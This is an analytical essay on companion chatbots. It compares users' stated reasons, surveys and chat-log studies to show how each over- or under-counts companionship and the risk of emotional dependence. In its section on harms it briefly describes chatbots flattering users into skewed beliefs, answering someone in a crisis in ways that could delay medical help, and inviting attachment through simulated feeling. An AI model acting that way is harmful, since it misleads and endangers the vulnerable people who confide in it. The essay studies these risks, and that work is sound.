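# What users' stated reasons for talking to companion chatbots show, and fail to show, about harm

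## Relational chatbots and the case for trusting what users say they want

A relational chatbot is a conversational AI that a person treats as a social partner, such as a friend, lover or confidant. Some companies sell products for this purpose. Replika, on the market since 2017, lets users choose a name, an avatar and a type of relationship for their companion, and Character.AI hosts characters to chat with. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also count when someone uses them for company.

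People readily say they talk to companion chatbots for fun, curiosity, advice or company. But what keeps them talking may not be good for them, which is a problem if a developer simply relies on those answers to decide how a model should behave.

The definition depends on what the user does, whatever the product's label. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that the user's perception of being in a relationship gives the interaction its significance. They say it is largely irrelevant whether the machine reciprocates, since one-sided attachments between humans also affect behaviour and wellbeing. They take three things a person would have to perceive from the psychology of human relationships: that each side's behaviour affects the other, that no substitute would do, and that past conversations shape later ones.

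Many people who talk to AI socially use a general assistant. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who talk to text-based AI for social purposes. When asked about their companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 19.7% named a dedicated companion app. Everyone in the sample already used AI socially, so the figure doesn't show how many ChatGPT users want company. People also use these products for purposes other than the advertised ones. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30. They found that some people used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant.

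People can treat a chatbot as a partner without believing that it feels anything. Sahandi and Banks sorted their respondents into five groups by the kind of bond they reported. Even the most attached group, 6.5% of the sample, averaged 3.94 on a seven-point scale of whether the AI has experiences such as joy or fear, just under the midpoint. So a user who says "I know it's only a program" may still treat it as a companion.

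### Four records of one user

Take an invented user, Petra, who has moved to a new city and downloads a character app one Sunday.

A few weeks later, a researcher asks for her main reason for using the chatbot, and she picks "entertainment". That is her **stated motive**, the reason a person gives in a survey, an interview or a chat. Her answer depends partly on how the questionnaire is designed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) asked Character.AI users for their primary use and also had them rate companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity separately. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) let people in relationships with AI companions select several original intentions, but combined curiosity and entertainment into one option.

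Her chat history shows that most evenings she plays out a story with a fictional ship's captain for half an hour, then talks to the captain about her manager and whether she was right to move. This is her **observed use**, meaning what she does in the conversation records, as classified by a human reader or a model. A classifier would probably label a good part of it **companionship use**, meaning that she treats the chatbot as a friend, partner or source of emotional support.

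Petra also rates the captain's replies, nearly always highly. Companies can easily collect this **approval in the moment** and consider it alongside her **engagement**, which is how much and how often she uses the app and whether she comes back. Neither measure establishes how much she enjoys the app, because liking an experience and wanting to repeat it don't always occur together. Both also differ from **endorsement on reflection**, the approval she would give her own habit after informed and unhurried thought.

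Her **wellbeing** over time can also be measured, using scales of life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support or mental health. Suppose she fills in a loneliness scale in March and again in September, and her score has risen. The captain might have caused the increase, but so might the move. Researchers call the general problem **selection**. People who are already lonely or unwell may choose to use chatbots for companionship, so this use and poor wellbeing can be correlated even if the use causes no harm.

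All four records could be accurate, and Petra does find the app entertaining. But one night she writes that the captain is the only one who understands her. The model could stay in the story, or step out of it and ask about her friends. It could also respond with **relationship-seeking** behaviour, which invites a bond through simulated feeling, personal disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Her survey answer favours staying in the story, though her chat history makes that choice less obvious.

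### Asking audiences what they get

Communication researchers were asking people why they use a medium, and building on the answers, long before chatbots existed. In the 1940s they began asking radio listeners what they got from soap operas, and listeners reported advice, support and emotional release. This approach, called uses and gratifications theory, focuses on what people do with media rather than on the usual question of how media affect them.

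*On the Use of the Mass Media for Important Things* (Katz, Gurevitch and Haas, 1973) is the classic demonstration. Interviewers asked a representative sample of 1,500 Israeli adults how important each of 35 needs was to them, such as the need "to keep up with the way the government performs its functions". When someone rated a need at least somewhat important, the interviewer asked how much radio, television, newspapers, books and films each helped them meet it. If a medium didn't help, the interviewer asked whether it got in the way. The last question was what else helped.

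Books ranked first for knowing oneself, and newspapers for matters of state. Friends ranked above all the media for many personal needs, including being entertained. Only 16% of respondents rated escaping everyday reality as very important, compared with 90% for feeling pride in having a state. Katz and colleagues attributed the low figure for escape partly to a restrained national attitude to self-indulgence, which leaves open whether Israelis felt little need to escape or thought it improper to say so.

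They were candid about what the method needs. It works, they wrote, only if respondents know what they need and can tell which things satisfy it. A year later Katz, Jay Blumler and Gurevitch set out five assumptions for the whole approach, which Montgomery College's *Uses and Gratifications Theory*, a textbook chapter, quotes in full:

- Audiences are active and pursue goals.
- The initiative in matching a need to a medium lies with the audience member.
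- Media compete with other ways of meeting the same need.
- People know themselves well enough to report their motives, or at least to recognise them in a list.
- Researchers should suspend value judgements while they explore what audiences want.

That last item is a rule for doing research, and following it shows what people value in a medium but not whether the medium is good for them. The critic Ien Ang objected that the approach assumes media always serve some function for people, and so risks justifying whatever the media industry already does. Later researchers also distinguished the gratifications people seek from those they obtain. In a 1980 study of television news, Philip Palmgreen and colleagues found that each gratification sought correlated moderately or strongly with the same gratification obtained, but that the two did not always match.

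In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) apply the theory to AI companions. They interviewed 20 people from Reddit companionship forums, some of whom used Replika or Kindroid and others ChatGPT or Claude. Interviewees described four familiar gratifications: emotional release, self-expression without judgement, the sense of being heard, and affirmation of their identity. But the way they got them had changed. They saw constant availability, memory and responsiveness as the qualities of a partner. One complained that therapists are absent when the trouble happens, whereas "ChatGPT was there always."

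Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot adjusts to its user during the conversation, so some of the gratification comes from the exchange itself, and the user may not have wanted it beforehand. Eom and Renner also say that interviews of this kind cannot establish whether companion chatbots improve wellbeing, deepen isolation or produce dependency.

### The harms at issue

**Emotional dependence** is feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when it is unavailable. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) studies a closely related problem, use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. Its signs, drawn from research on gaming and internet addiction, include preoccupation, needing more use to get the same satisfaction, losing track of time, dropping other interests and using the system to escape a low mood. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify,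 since someone can use a chatbot all day on purpose and under control.

**Displacement**, when chatbot use takes the place of time with other people, can be hard to spot. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees chats with an AI on the couch in the evening while their husband programs upstairs. Whether this is displacement depends on what the couple would otherwise have done.

**Distorted judgement** means that a chatbot's agreement or flattery leaves someone with false beliefs or a skewed view of their own situation. Manoli and colleagues mention headlines about "AI-induced psychosis", which is the extreme form. Another of Eom and Renner's interviews shows a milder risk. A man told his companion about a misunderstanding with his wife and came away feeling that he now knew what was going on. He may well have been right, but the companion had heard only his side.

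**Mishandled crises** occur when a person in danger gets a reply that delays help or makes matters worse. One interviewee described waking at night unsure whether they were having an asthma attack or an anxiety attack, and valued a chatbot that could talk them through it. This can comfort someone with anxiety, but it could dangerously delay treatment for asthma. Good outcomes do occur. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 4.2% of users credited companions with helping them through a crisis, though people whose crises went badly are presumably less likely to post there.

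### The argument from stated motives

The case for letting users' own reasons decide how a model treats them has four premises:

1. People report their reasons accurately.
2. The reasons stay the same.
3. The reasons show who is at risk.
4. Getting what one came for is good for one.

The model should therefore give users what they say they came for. For Petra, this would mean a good story, a captain who stays in character, and no questions about her social life.

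If the premises about accuracy and stability both hold, a developer can ask users for their reasons once and rely on the answer. The premise about risk lets the developer identify whom to protect, and the premise about benefit implies that users who get what they want are better off. A failure of the benefit premise would be more serious than a failure of accuracy or stability. If people misreport their reasons or their reasons change, a developer can ask better questions or ask more often. But if getting what they came for can be bad for users, the conclusion doesn't follow even when their answers are perfectly accurate.

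Similar reasoning is already common in AI development. Kirk and colleagues point out that conventional work on aligning AI with human goals treats those goals as stable, fixed in advance and independent of the interaction. They reject all three assumptions, but the assumptions are more defensible than that rejection might suggest.

The obvious defence of the accuracy of users' stated motives is that nobody else is better placed to know them. Suh and colleagues note that motives may be invisible in usage logs, so researchers have to ask. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users' surveys and chats, acknowledges that a romantic scene in a transcript could be a bond or a piece of fiction, and the user is the one who can say which. The theory also requires little of users, since recognising a motive in a list is easier than explaining oneself from scratch.

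Suh and colleagues followed 114 American adults for about 14 months, using a questionnaire that scores four motives for using chatbots: instrumental (information, learning), entertainment, social and escape. Motivation scores a year apart correlated at 0.75, so people who were more motivated than others at first mostly still were a year later. The correlation would be the same if everyone's motivation had risen or fallen by the same amount. Before the follow-up year, 69 of the participants had spent five weeks using a chatbot daily for social and emotional conversations, as the researchers had instructed. A year later, their social and escape motives did not differ detectably from those of the other participants, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

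The same study is the best evidence for treating motives as a warning sign. People one standard deviation higher in overall motivation scored about 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. Those who had reported any social or escape motive scored about half a point higher than those who had reported neither. Loneliness, impulsivity and mental-health status at the start predicted little, although Suh and colleagues call that result inconclusive because the study had so few participants.

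The findings complicate Petra's case because entertainment and instrumental motives also predicted later problems, and the researchers could not statistically separate the four motives. How strongly people wanted to use AI predicted problems, but which reason they gave added no detectable predictive value. On this evidence, giving "entertainment" as a reason does not indicate low risk. The evidence also mostly concerns mild problems, since only seven of the 114 participants scored above the scale's midpoint.

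The premise that users benefit from getting what they want rests on respect for adults. Someone who wants a laugh and gets one is, other things being equal, better off, and a company that decides otherwise on their behalf should give them a reason. Some users stop once they have what they came for. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees used a therapeutic chatbot daily for six months to analyse social interactions, then deleted it when they realised they could now manage without it.

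Sahandi and Banks's survey results are encouraging up to a point. The sense of closeness and care that people drew from their AI averaged 2.67 out of 7 in the least attached group and 6.00 in the most attached. Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in that score, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The most attached users were the least lonely on average, though people with fuller lives may simply find it easier to bond with anything. Those who come for closeness do seem to feel it, but a single survey can't show whether they end up less lonely.

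## Why surveys and usage logs report such different amounts of companionship

Estimates of how much people use AI for company range from a third of young people to a fraction of one per cent of conversations. The high figures come from surveys, in which people say whether they have ever used a chatbot this way, and the low ones come from usage logs, the records AI companies keep of what people type. Both can be right, because something a third of users have tried may still be a tiny share of their conversations. A developer who read only one of these sources might conclude that companionship is too rare to design for, or that a third of users are attached to a chatbot.

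### What the surveys counted

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault also writes that 33% "had" an AI companion, which sounds more like an ongoing relationship. Someone who once told ChatGPT about a bad day might say they had used it as a companion but not that they had one.

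The figure doesn't show how often people do this. Nearly half of the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI for any purpose only a few times or not at all in the past month. In most countries, those with AI companions tended to rate the relationship as middling. They also reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers say they can't tell which came first.

Elon University's 2026 poll, *The Rise of AI Companions*, shares its title with the Character.AI study mentioned earlier but is a separate piece of work. In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov questioned American adults who use the internet, and 27% of them qualified as "AI companion users". To qualify, a person had to use AI chatbots at least occasionally and to have used one in the past six months for any of these purposes:

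- amusement or entertainment
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing feelings
- roleplaying situations they might face
- romantic chat

So someone who asked Gemini for a limerick in March counted as an AI companion user in May. Entertainment was by far the most common purpose among these users, at 66%. Personal advice was a purpose for 38%, while 20% had wanted company when lonely and 9% had used AI for romantic chat.

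If Elon's survey had left entertainment off the list, at least the 38% of the group who had asked for personal advice would still have qualified, and possibly the whole group would have. The headline figure would then have been between 10% and 27% of online adults.

Wording also made a large difference within the poll. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 17% of companion users said AI had become "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when the other options were just a tool or mostly a tool. When asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated. In the list of uses, 20% ticked loneliness, but 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". The same 1,000 people answered all these questions in one survey, so differences between samples can't explain the gaps.

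The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, reported in 2025 that about a third of UK adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only about 4% did so daily. The one-third figure comes from the intake survey for a trial and covers both long talks about grief and a few minutes of idle chat.

Two 2025 surveys of American teenagers are even further apart. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, from the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once, and described companions as digital friends or characters that one can text or talk to at any time. The Pew Research Center found that 12% of teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. A teenager who had only once chatted with a cartoon character for fun could be included in Common Sense's figure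 but not in Pew's.

### The reasons people give

Loneliness is seldom the leading reason in these surveys, even among committed users. The teenagers in the Common Sense survey most often cited entertainment (30%) or curiosity about the technology (28%). *Chatbot Companionship*, a 2024 MIT Media Lab paper by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Only 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health.

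Elon's results suggest that whether someone uses a chatbot for entertainment is a poor predictor of what else they use it for. Among companion users who used chatbots only a few times a year, 76% had used them for entertainment, compared with 66% of daily users. Emotional uses differed much more. Only 4% of the occasional users had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 44% of daily users, and 11% had turned to it when lonely, compared with 29%. The occasional group is small, about 80 people, but the gap in discussing feelings is too wide to be due to sampling error.

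This matters for the premise that users' reasons show who is at risk. Most daily users in Elon's sample could truthfully give "entertainment" as a reason, and many of them also talk to the chatbot about their feelings. A questionnaire that asked only for their main reason would miss some of those conversations.

### What the logs counted

The best-known log figure comes from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts. It used Clio, an automated tool that sorts and summarises chats while keeping individual conversations private. Anthropic first removed conversations focused on creating content, such as stories, blog posts and fictional dialogues. It then kept only "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological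 needs, and dropped any roleplay with fewer than four messages from the human.

That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original total. Most of them involved interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

Some of the gap is particular to Claude. Anthropic trains the model to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and says that platforms built for companionship may see very different patterns. People looking for company also mostly use other chatbots. In the Elon survey, only 3% of companion users said they used Claude most, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 27% for Gemini.

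ChatGPT's figures are also low. OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* cites these numbers to call it a myth that AI is becoming our therapist and companion. But 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is about 47 million, and the percentage doesn't show how many people send them.

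OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also sorts the same usage by what the user was trying to do. It classes 11% as "expressing", in which the user is neither asking for something nor getting a task done, and which usually involves personal reflection, exploration or play. A question about how to apologise to a sister would presumably count as asking, even though its topic is a relationship. Neither the topic category nor "expressing" measures companionship directly, and the choice between them changes the figure about sixfold.

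Newer figures don't settle whether companionship is growing. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a random sample of one million conversations sought personal guidance. This is about twice the 2.9% reported less than a year earlier, but the two studies used different categories. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*, a trade site's summary, lists legal, financial and consumer questions among the kinds of guidance and reports that the sample shrank to about 639,000 when limited to unique users. Even a sample with one conversation per user can't show how many people ever seek guidance, because someone who does so once in 50 conversations will usually be represented by one of the other 49.

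The main figures compare as follows.

| Source | Date | Unit and population | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, as reported by Gault | Published November 2026 | People aged 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Elon's *The Rise of AI Companions* | May 2026 | US adults online | Any of seven purposes, including entertainment, in the past six months | 27% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | UK adults | Emotional support or social interaction in the past year | About a third |
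| Common Sense Media | 2025 | US teenagers aged 13–17 | Using an AI companion at least once | 72% |
| Pew Research Center | 2025 | US teenagers | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Claude conversations | Personal exchange driven by emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Claude conversations | Companionship or roleplay | Under 0.5% |
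| OpenAI's study, as cited by United Nations University | 2025 | ChatGPT messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Claude conversations | Seeking personal guidance | About 6% |

### Who holds the 2.9%?

If a chatbot has 100 users who each hold 50 conversations a month, and 2.9% of those 5,000 conversations are affective, there are 145 affective conversations. They could come from 33 people who had four or five each, or from three people who had about 48 each and used the chatbot for almost nothing else. A log study would report 2.9% in both cases, but a survey asking users whether they had turned to the chatbot for support that month would find 33% in the first case and 3% in the second.

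If 33 people have such a conversation about once a week, the main worry is probably a single bad reply rather than emotional dependence. Any of them might write on a night when they are in danger, or take a flattering answer as proof that they were right in a family quarrel. The developer would need the model to handle these conversations well for every user, including those with no history of emotional conversations.

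If three people have nearly all of these conversations, each is turning to the chatbot for support more than once a day. That makes dependence and displacement more plausible, though 48 short chats on the bus needn't displace anything. The developer would have to look at patterns across conversations, because each reply could be sensible even if the habit was harmful.

An average would also hide these three people. If the habit raised each one's loneliness score by a full point and nobody else's changed, the average for all 100 users would rise by 0.03 points, which an ordinary study would be very unlikely to detect.

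Real users may not fit either pattern. The 145 conversations could also come from thirty people with two each, plus one person with 42 and another with 43, in which case the developer would have both problems.

The affective share also depends on whether we count conversations or messages. If the 145 affective conversations had 40 messages each and the other 4,855 had six, the affective ones would make up 2.9% of conversations but about 17% of messages. Anthropic did no user-level analysis for its 2025 study, and it says this limitation makes emotional dependence hard to study. Its 2.9% figure is therefore compatible with any of these patterns.

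### Counting people in chat histories

Researchers can measure companionship better if they have each person's full chat history. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their records, then donated them. The histories contain about 825,000 turns, each a message and its reply. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an advisor or a companion in each turn.

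The same set of records can give different figures for companionship, depending on whether one counts turns or people. Companion turns made up 14.2% of all turns, but the share of participants with at least one companion turn in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

In the same study, companion turns made up 5.7% of the average participant's turns in May 2024 and 9.1% by mid-2025, both well below the 14.2% for all participants' turns combined. The most likely explanation is that the people who used ChatGPT most as a companion also wrote more than everyone else, as in the invented case of the three heavy users, though less extreme.

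The study's users were not typical, because all of them had held at least 100 conversations and been active for at least 90 days. The companion label also covered much of what Anthropic filtered out, since roleplay was the topic of 43.3% of companion use and mental health was the topic of 24.3%.

The 70% figure is less reliable than the 14.2%, because a single turn is enough to count someone for the month. The classifier's relationship labels matched human judgements only 72% of the time. The average participant produced about 117 turns a month. If the classifier wrongly marked one turn in 100 as companionship, and its errors were independent, it would flag someone with that many turns in about 69% of months even if they never used ChatGPT as a companion. Heavier use over time would also push the figure up, because more turns mean more chances for a mistake. The monthly count of people is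 therefore weak evidence that companionship grew, though the growth may well be real.

The participants' own accounts also differ from the logs. When Karnam and colleagues asked about their main purposes, 71% named learning and education, 67% daily life and decision support, and 46% entertainment and casual conversation. These answers are compatible with the logs, since someone can use ChatGPT mainly for coursework and still confide in it on a bad night.

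### One label or several

Log studies often give each conversation or message a single main label, so they don't record secondary purposes. A classifier that had to choose one purpose for Petra's evening conversations with her ship's captain would probably choose fiction over the talk about her manager. Anthropic's filter for content creation might have removed those conversations before anyone looked for emotional needs. In Elon's poll, she could tick both entertainment and discussing her feelings, and either answer would count her as a companion user.

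Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* shows the size of this effect. In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. It asked what they would ideally have AI do for them, and then whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. Claude sorted each answer about what AI had already done into a single category, and 6.1% fell under emotional support. When it looked for any substantive mention of emotional support as a benefit anywhere in the interview, it found one in 16% of interviews, mostly from people who had experienced the benefit themselves.

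Hopes for companionship are even harder to find under a single label. Anthropic grouped them with therapy, physical health and self-understanding under "personal transformation", which covered 13.7% of the people interviewed. About 5% of that group, or 0.7% of all interviewees, wanted a romantic connection with AI.

Emotional dependence came up as a possible harm in 12% of the interviews, and 5% of interviewees had seen it first-hand. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. One graduate student had begun telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and said it felt like "an emotional affair". A researcher who recorded only what that student liked about AI would miss the worry.

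These interviews can't show how common dependence is among AI users generally, because the participants were active Claude users who chose to take part and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. But both counts of emotional support come from the same people in the same conversations, so a difference in participants can't explain why one is 6.1% and the other 16%. Some of the difference may arise because one count came from a question about what AI had already done while the other included hopes, though 13% described support they had already experienced.

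### How many people might be at risk

For a developer worried about dependence, Elon's narrower questions are more useful than the broad surveys, which count too many people, or the conversation logs, which don't count people. Converting Elon's percentages for companion users into shares of all online American adults gives about 5% who say AI has become somewhat like a friend or confidante, roughly 6% who would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, and 10% who feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. The UK figure for daily emotional or social use, about 4%, is close to the lowest of these.

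These are still measures of attachment and habit, and many of the people they count may be fine. The question about missing AI comes closest to emotional dependence as defined earlier, but people can miss something a lot without being distressed by its absence. Even so, between one adult in 25 and one in ten is a much more sensible starting point than a third of the population or half a per cent of conversations.

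## Three measures of companionship in the same Character.AI users

Surveys and usage logs mostly cover different people, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their results comes from the measure and how much from the sample. *The Rise of AI Companions*, the Character.AI study mentioned earlier, avoids this problem by measuring companionship in three ways in one group of users. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock, Robert Kraut and Diyi Yang published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

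The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Everyone had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. In all, 1,131 people completed the survey, and about half had used the app for more than a year. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories for another $20, totaling 4,664 sessions and about 465,000 messages. The 2025 preprint had 244 donors and slightly different results.

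### How the researchers measured companionship

The survey asked participants to choose one primary use of character chatbots: productivity, entertainment, curiosity, "social/relational" or other. Only 11.8% chose the social option, which the researchers call companionship in their results, though participants never saw that word. The option described chatbots as "a personal, human-like means of interaction with social value", or as a way to strengthen interactions with other people. The 11.8% might therefore leave out some people who are in love with a character and include some who rehearse small talk for parties.

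The survey also asked people to describe their relationship with character chatbots in a few keywords. GPT-4o sorted the keywords into the same types of use, and one person could fall under several. "Friend and tool", for example, counted as both companionship and productivity. On this measure, 51.0% of people described a companion. In the preprint, 11.8% used romantic terms such as "boyfriend" or "lover", about the same share as chose companionship of any kind as their main use.

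For the donated chats, the researchers used Llama 3-70B, running on their own server, to summarise the purpose of each session in at most two sentences. GPT-4o then classified each summary as one type of use. Each donor's score was the proportion of their sessions labelled as companionship, and 92.9% of donors reportedly had at least one such session.

If Petra wrote keywords like "storyteller, friend", she could therefore count as an entertainment user by her main use and as a companion user by her keywords.

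### What the forced choice catches and misses

The published percentages are enough to work out how well the forced choice and the keywords agree. Among people who did not choose companionship, 46.8% still described the chatbot in companionship terms. Since 51.0% of the whole sample did so, the counts must be roughly these:

| | Described a companion | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose companionship as main use | 110 | 23 | 133 |
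| Chose another main use | 467 | 531 | 998 |
| Total | 577 | 554 | 1,131 |

A developer who used the forced-choice question to identify the 577 people who describe a companion would find 110 of them, or about 19%. False alarms would be few, since 110 of the 133 people who choose companionship (about 83%) also describe a companion.

A developer learns something useful when a user chooses companionship, but very little when the user chooses another reason. The chance that a user describes a companion is 51% before we know their reason, and 47% if they chose entertainment, productivity or curiosity.

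These calculations assume that the keywords classify users correctly, but the question's wording may have influenced the answers. It gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. Two of these are companionship words, so anyone who copied an example at random would have had about an even chance of being counted as a companion user, close to the actual share of 51.0%. The word "relationship" in the question may also have nudged people towards describing one.

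But for the forced choice to find even half of the real companion users, the question would have to have misled about 357 of the 467 people in the table who chose another use (roughly three in four) into describing a companion without meaning it.

The keyword figure doesn't seem to depend much on which model sorted the descriptions either. *Living with AI Companions*, the same team's one-year follow-up, used a newer model and found companionship in 52% of the original descriptions from people who were still using chatbots. The team dropped the forced choice from the follow-up survey because people's uses so often overlapped.

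All 467 people may have answered accurately, since a person can use Character.AI mainly for fun and still think of one of its characters as a friend. But even if people report their reasons accurately, the premise that those reasons show who is at risk would still be doubtful. An app that asked this question at sign-up and gave extra protection only to people who chose companionship would leave out about four-fifths of the users who describe a companion.

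### Two figures that can't both be right

The chat histories should show how often people who came for something else end up using a character for company, but two figures in the May 2026 manuscript of *The Rise of AI Companions* conflict. The manuscript reports that 92.9% of all donors had at least one companionship conversation, and that 47.8% of those who hadn't chosen companionship as their main use had at least one.

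Donors who did choose companionship would raise the overall share, but there are too few of them to bring it to 0.929. If they made up a share *p* of the donors and all of them had a companionship conversation, the overall share would be *p* + 0.478 × (1 − *p*). To reach 0.929, *p* would have to be about 0.86, or about 205 of the 237 donors. Only about 133 people in the whole survey chose companionship. Even if all 133 had donated their chats, the overall share would be at most 77%.

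The real discrepancy is probably larger, because donors seem no more likely than other participants to have chosen companionship as their main use. If about 12% of donors chose it, the 47.8% figure implies that at most 54% of all donors had a companionship conversation. If the 92.9% figure is correct, at least 92% of the donors with other main uses had one.

The two figures may come from different definitions. The researchers labelled the chats by type of use and by topic, and a romantic role-play might count as companionship under one scheme and as entertainment under the other. The 47.8% may also be a share of sessions rather than people. The chats still support the broad finding that people who come for other reasons often have companionship conversations, but the share who do could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

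The topic figures have a similar problem. The preprint lists emotional and social support as a topic in 80.33% of donated sessions, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's announcement of the results, also reports more than 80% of sessions. But 196 of the preprint's 244 donors is 80.33%. The other five percentages in the list also match whole numbers of donors (190, 166, 75, 60 and 56), which suggests that the figures are shares of donors rather than sessions.

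Six such matches, to two decimal places, would be very unlikely if the percentages described 4,363 sessions, so they almost certainly describe people. That would mean about 80% of donors sought support from a character at some point. This is much less striking than 80% of all sessions being about support, because someone who sought support in one session out of twenty would count the same as someone who did so every night.

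### Role-play that looks like companionship

Character.AI is largely for fiction, so researchers trying to identify companionship in its chats have to separate users' own feelings from those of the characters they play. In the preprint, 78% of donors did storytelling or character role-play and 68% did romantic role-play, if these are also percentages of people.

The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* shows how hard it can be to separate role-play from users' sincere feelings. One summary, listed under emotional and social support, describes a user asking a wise and experienced being for help to overcome their timidity, find the strength to carry on a legacy and cope with their role in an ongoing conflict. The user could be describing their real life, but they sound much more like the hero of a fantasy novel. Another summary, listed under storytelling,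 describes an intimate conversation between a prince and a goblin girl who have swapped bodies. Here the fiction is obvious, though the user might still have sincere feelings about the character.

The labelling method probably made the problem worse. The researchers told Llama to leave out all names, including the chatbot's, and not to infer any intent beyond what the conversation stated. Removing names protects privacy, but a summary that named a famous wizard would be easier to recognise as fiction than one about a "wise and experienced being". GPT-4o then had to infer the most likely purpose whenever the summary didn't state it, and its instructions included no rule for romance or distress within a story.

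The summaries also covered sessions averaging about 100 messages, so a summary could easily omit ten sincere messages in the middle of an adventure. The labels may therefore miss some companionship as well as indicate some that isn't there.

Three human annotators checked GPT-4o's labels and agreed with them 93% of the time on average, which suggests that the model applied the categories sensibly. But reviewing existing labels tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch, and the annotators had no better evidence of what the user meant than the model had.

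The 92.9% figure has the same weakness as the monthly counts in the ChatGPT study by Karnam and colleagues, because one mislabelled session is enough to count someone as having had a companionship conversation. Donors gave an average of about 20 sessions each. If each session independently had a 5% chance of being wrongly labelled as companionship, about 64% of people with 20 sessions and no companionship conversations would still be counted. The proportion of sessions, which the researchers used in their wellbeing analysis, is much less sensitive to occasional errors.

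### Companionship and lower wellbeing

Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing by asking people to rate six statements from 1 to 7, including "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely". They reversed the ratings for the negative statements, then averaged all six. The typical score was about 4.8.

Companionship was associated with lower wellbeing on all three measures. The coefficient was −0.48 for choosing companionship as one's main use, −0.32 for describing a companion and −0.27 for having a larger proportion of companionship sessions. People who chose companionship scored about half a point lower than people who didn't, after adjusting for age, gender, relationship status, time on the app and intensity of use. That's a substantial difference, about the same as how much lower single people scored than people with partners in the preprint. The −0.27 isn't directly comparable with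 the other two coefficients because it's based on a proportion of sessions, not a yes-or-no answer.

The stated motive is more strongly linked to wellbeing than the keywords are, probably because people who put company ahead of fun are more invested in that company, whereas the 577 who described a companion include some who would casually call a chatbot a friend.

For a developer, though, the size of the group matters as well as the size of the gap. Multiplying the two gives about 64 points of lower wellbeing for the people who chose companionship (133 × 0.48) and about 185 for the people who described a companion (577 × 0.32). The coefficients are only correlations, so these totals don't measure damage done by chatbots. But they suggest that a filter based on stated motive would miss much of the low wellbeing associated with companionship, even though the people it selects are the worst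 off on average.

The half-point gap may also overstate how useful the stated motive is on its own as a warning sign, because it compares people who use chatbots equally intensively. A developer who has only the survey answer can't make that adjustment. The gap was smaller in preprint models that left out intensity, at 0.28 in one that included willingness to disclose personal information and 0.22 in one that included the size of people's social networks.

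### Intensity, self-disclosure and social networks

Heavy use in general did not go with lower wellbeing. In the full sample, people who used chatbots more intensively reported *higher* wellbeing.

This is less surprising given the items on the intensity scale. Only one of the seven is about time spent. Others cover whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, whether chatbots are part of their routine, and whether they'd be sorry to lose them. People who feel good about their lives may also feel good about their hobbies, including chatbots. Another item is the number of chatbots people feel comfortable discussing private matters with, which is close to a measure of companionship.

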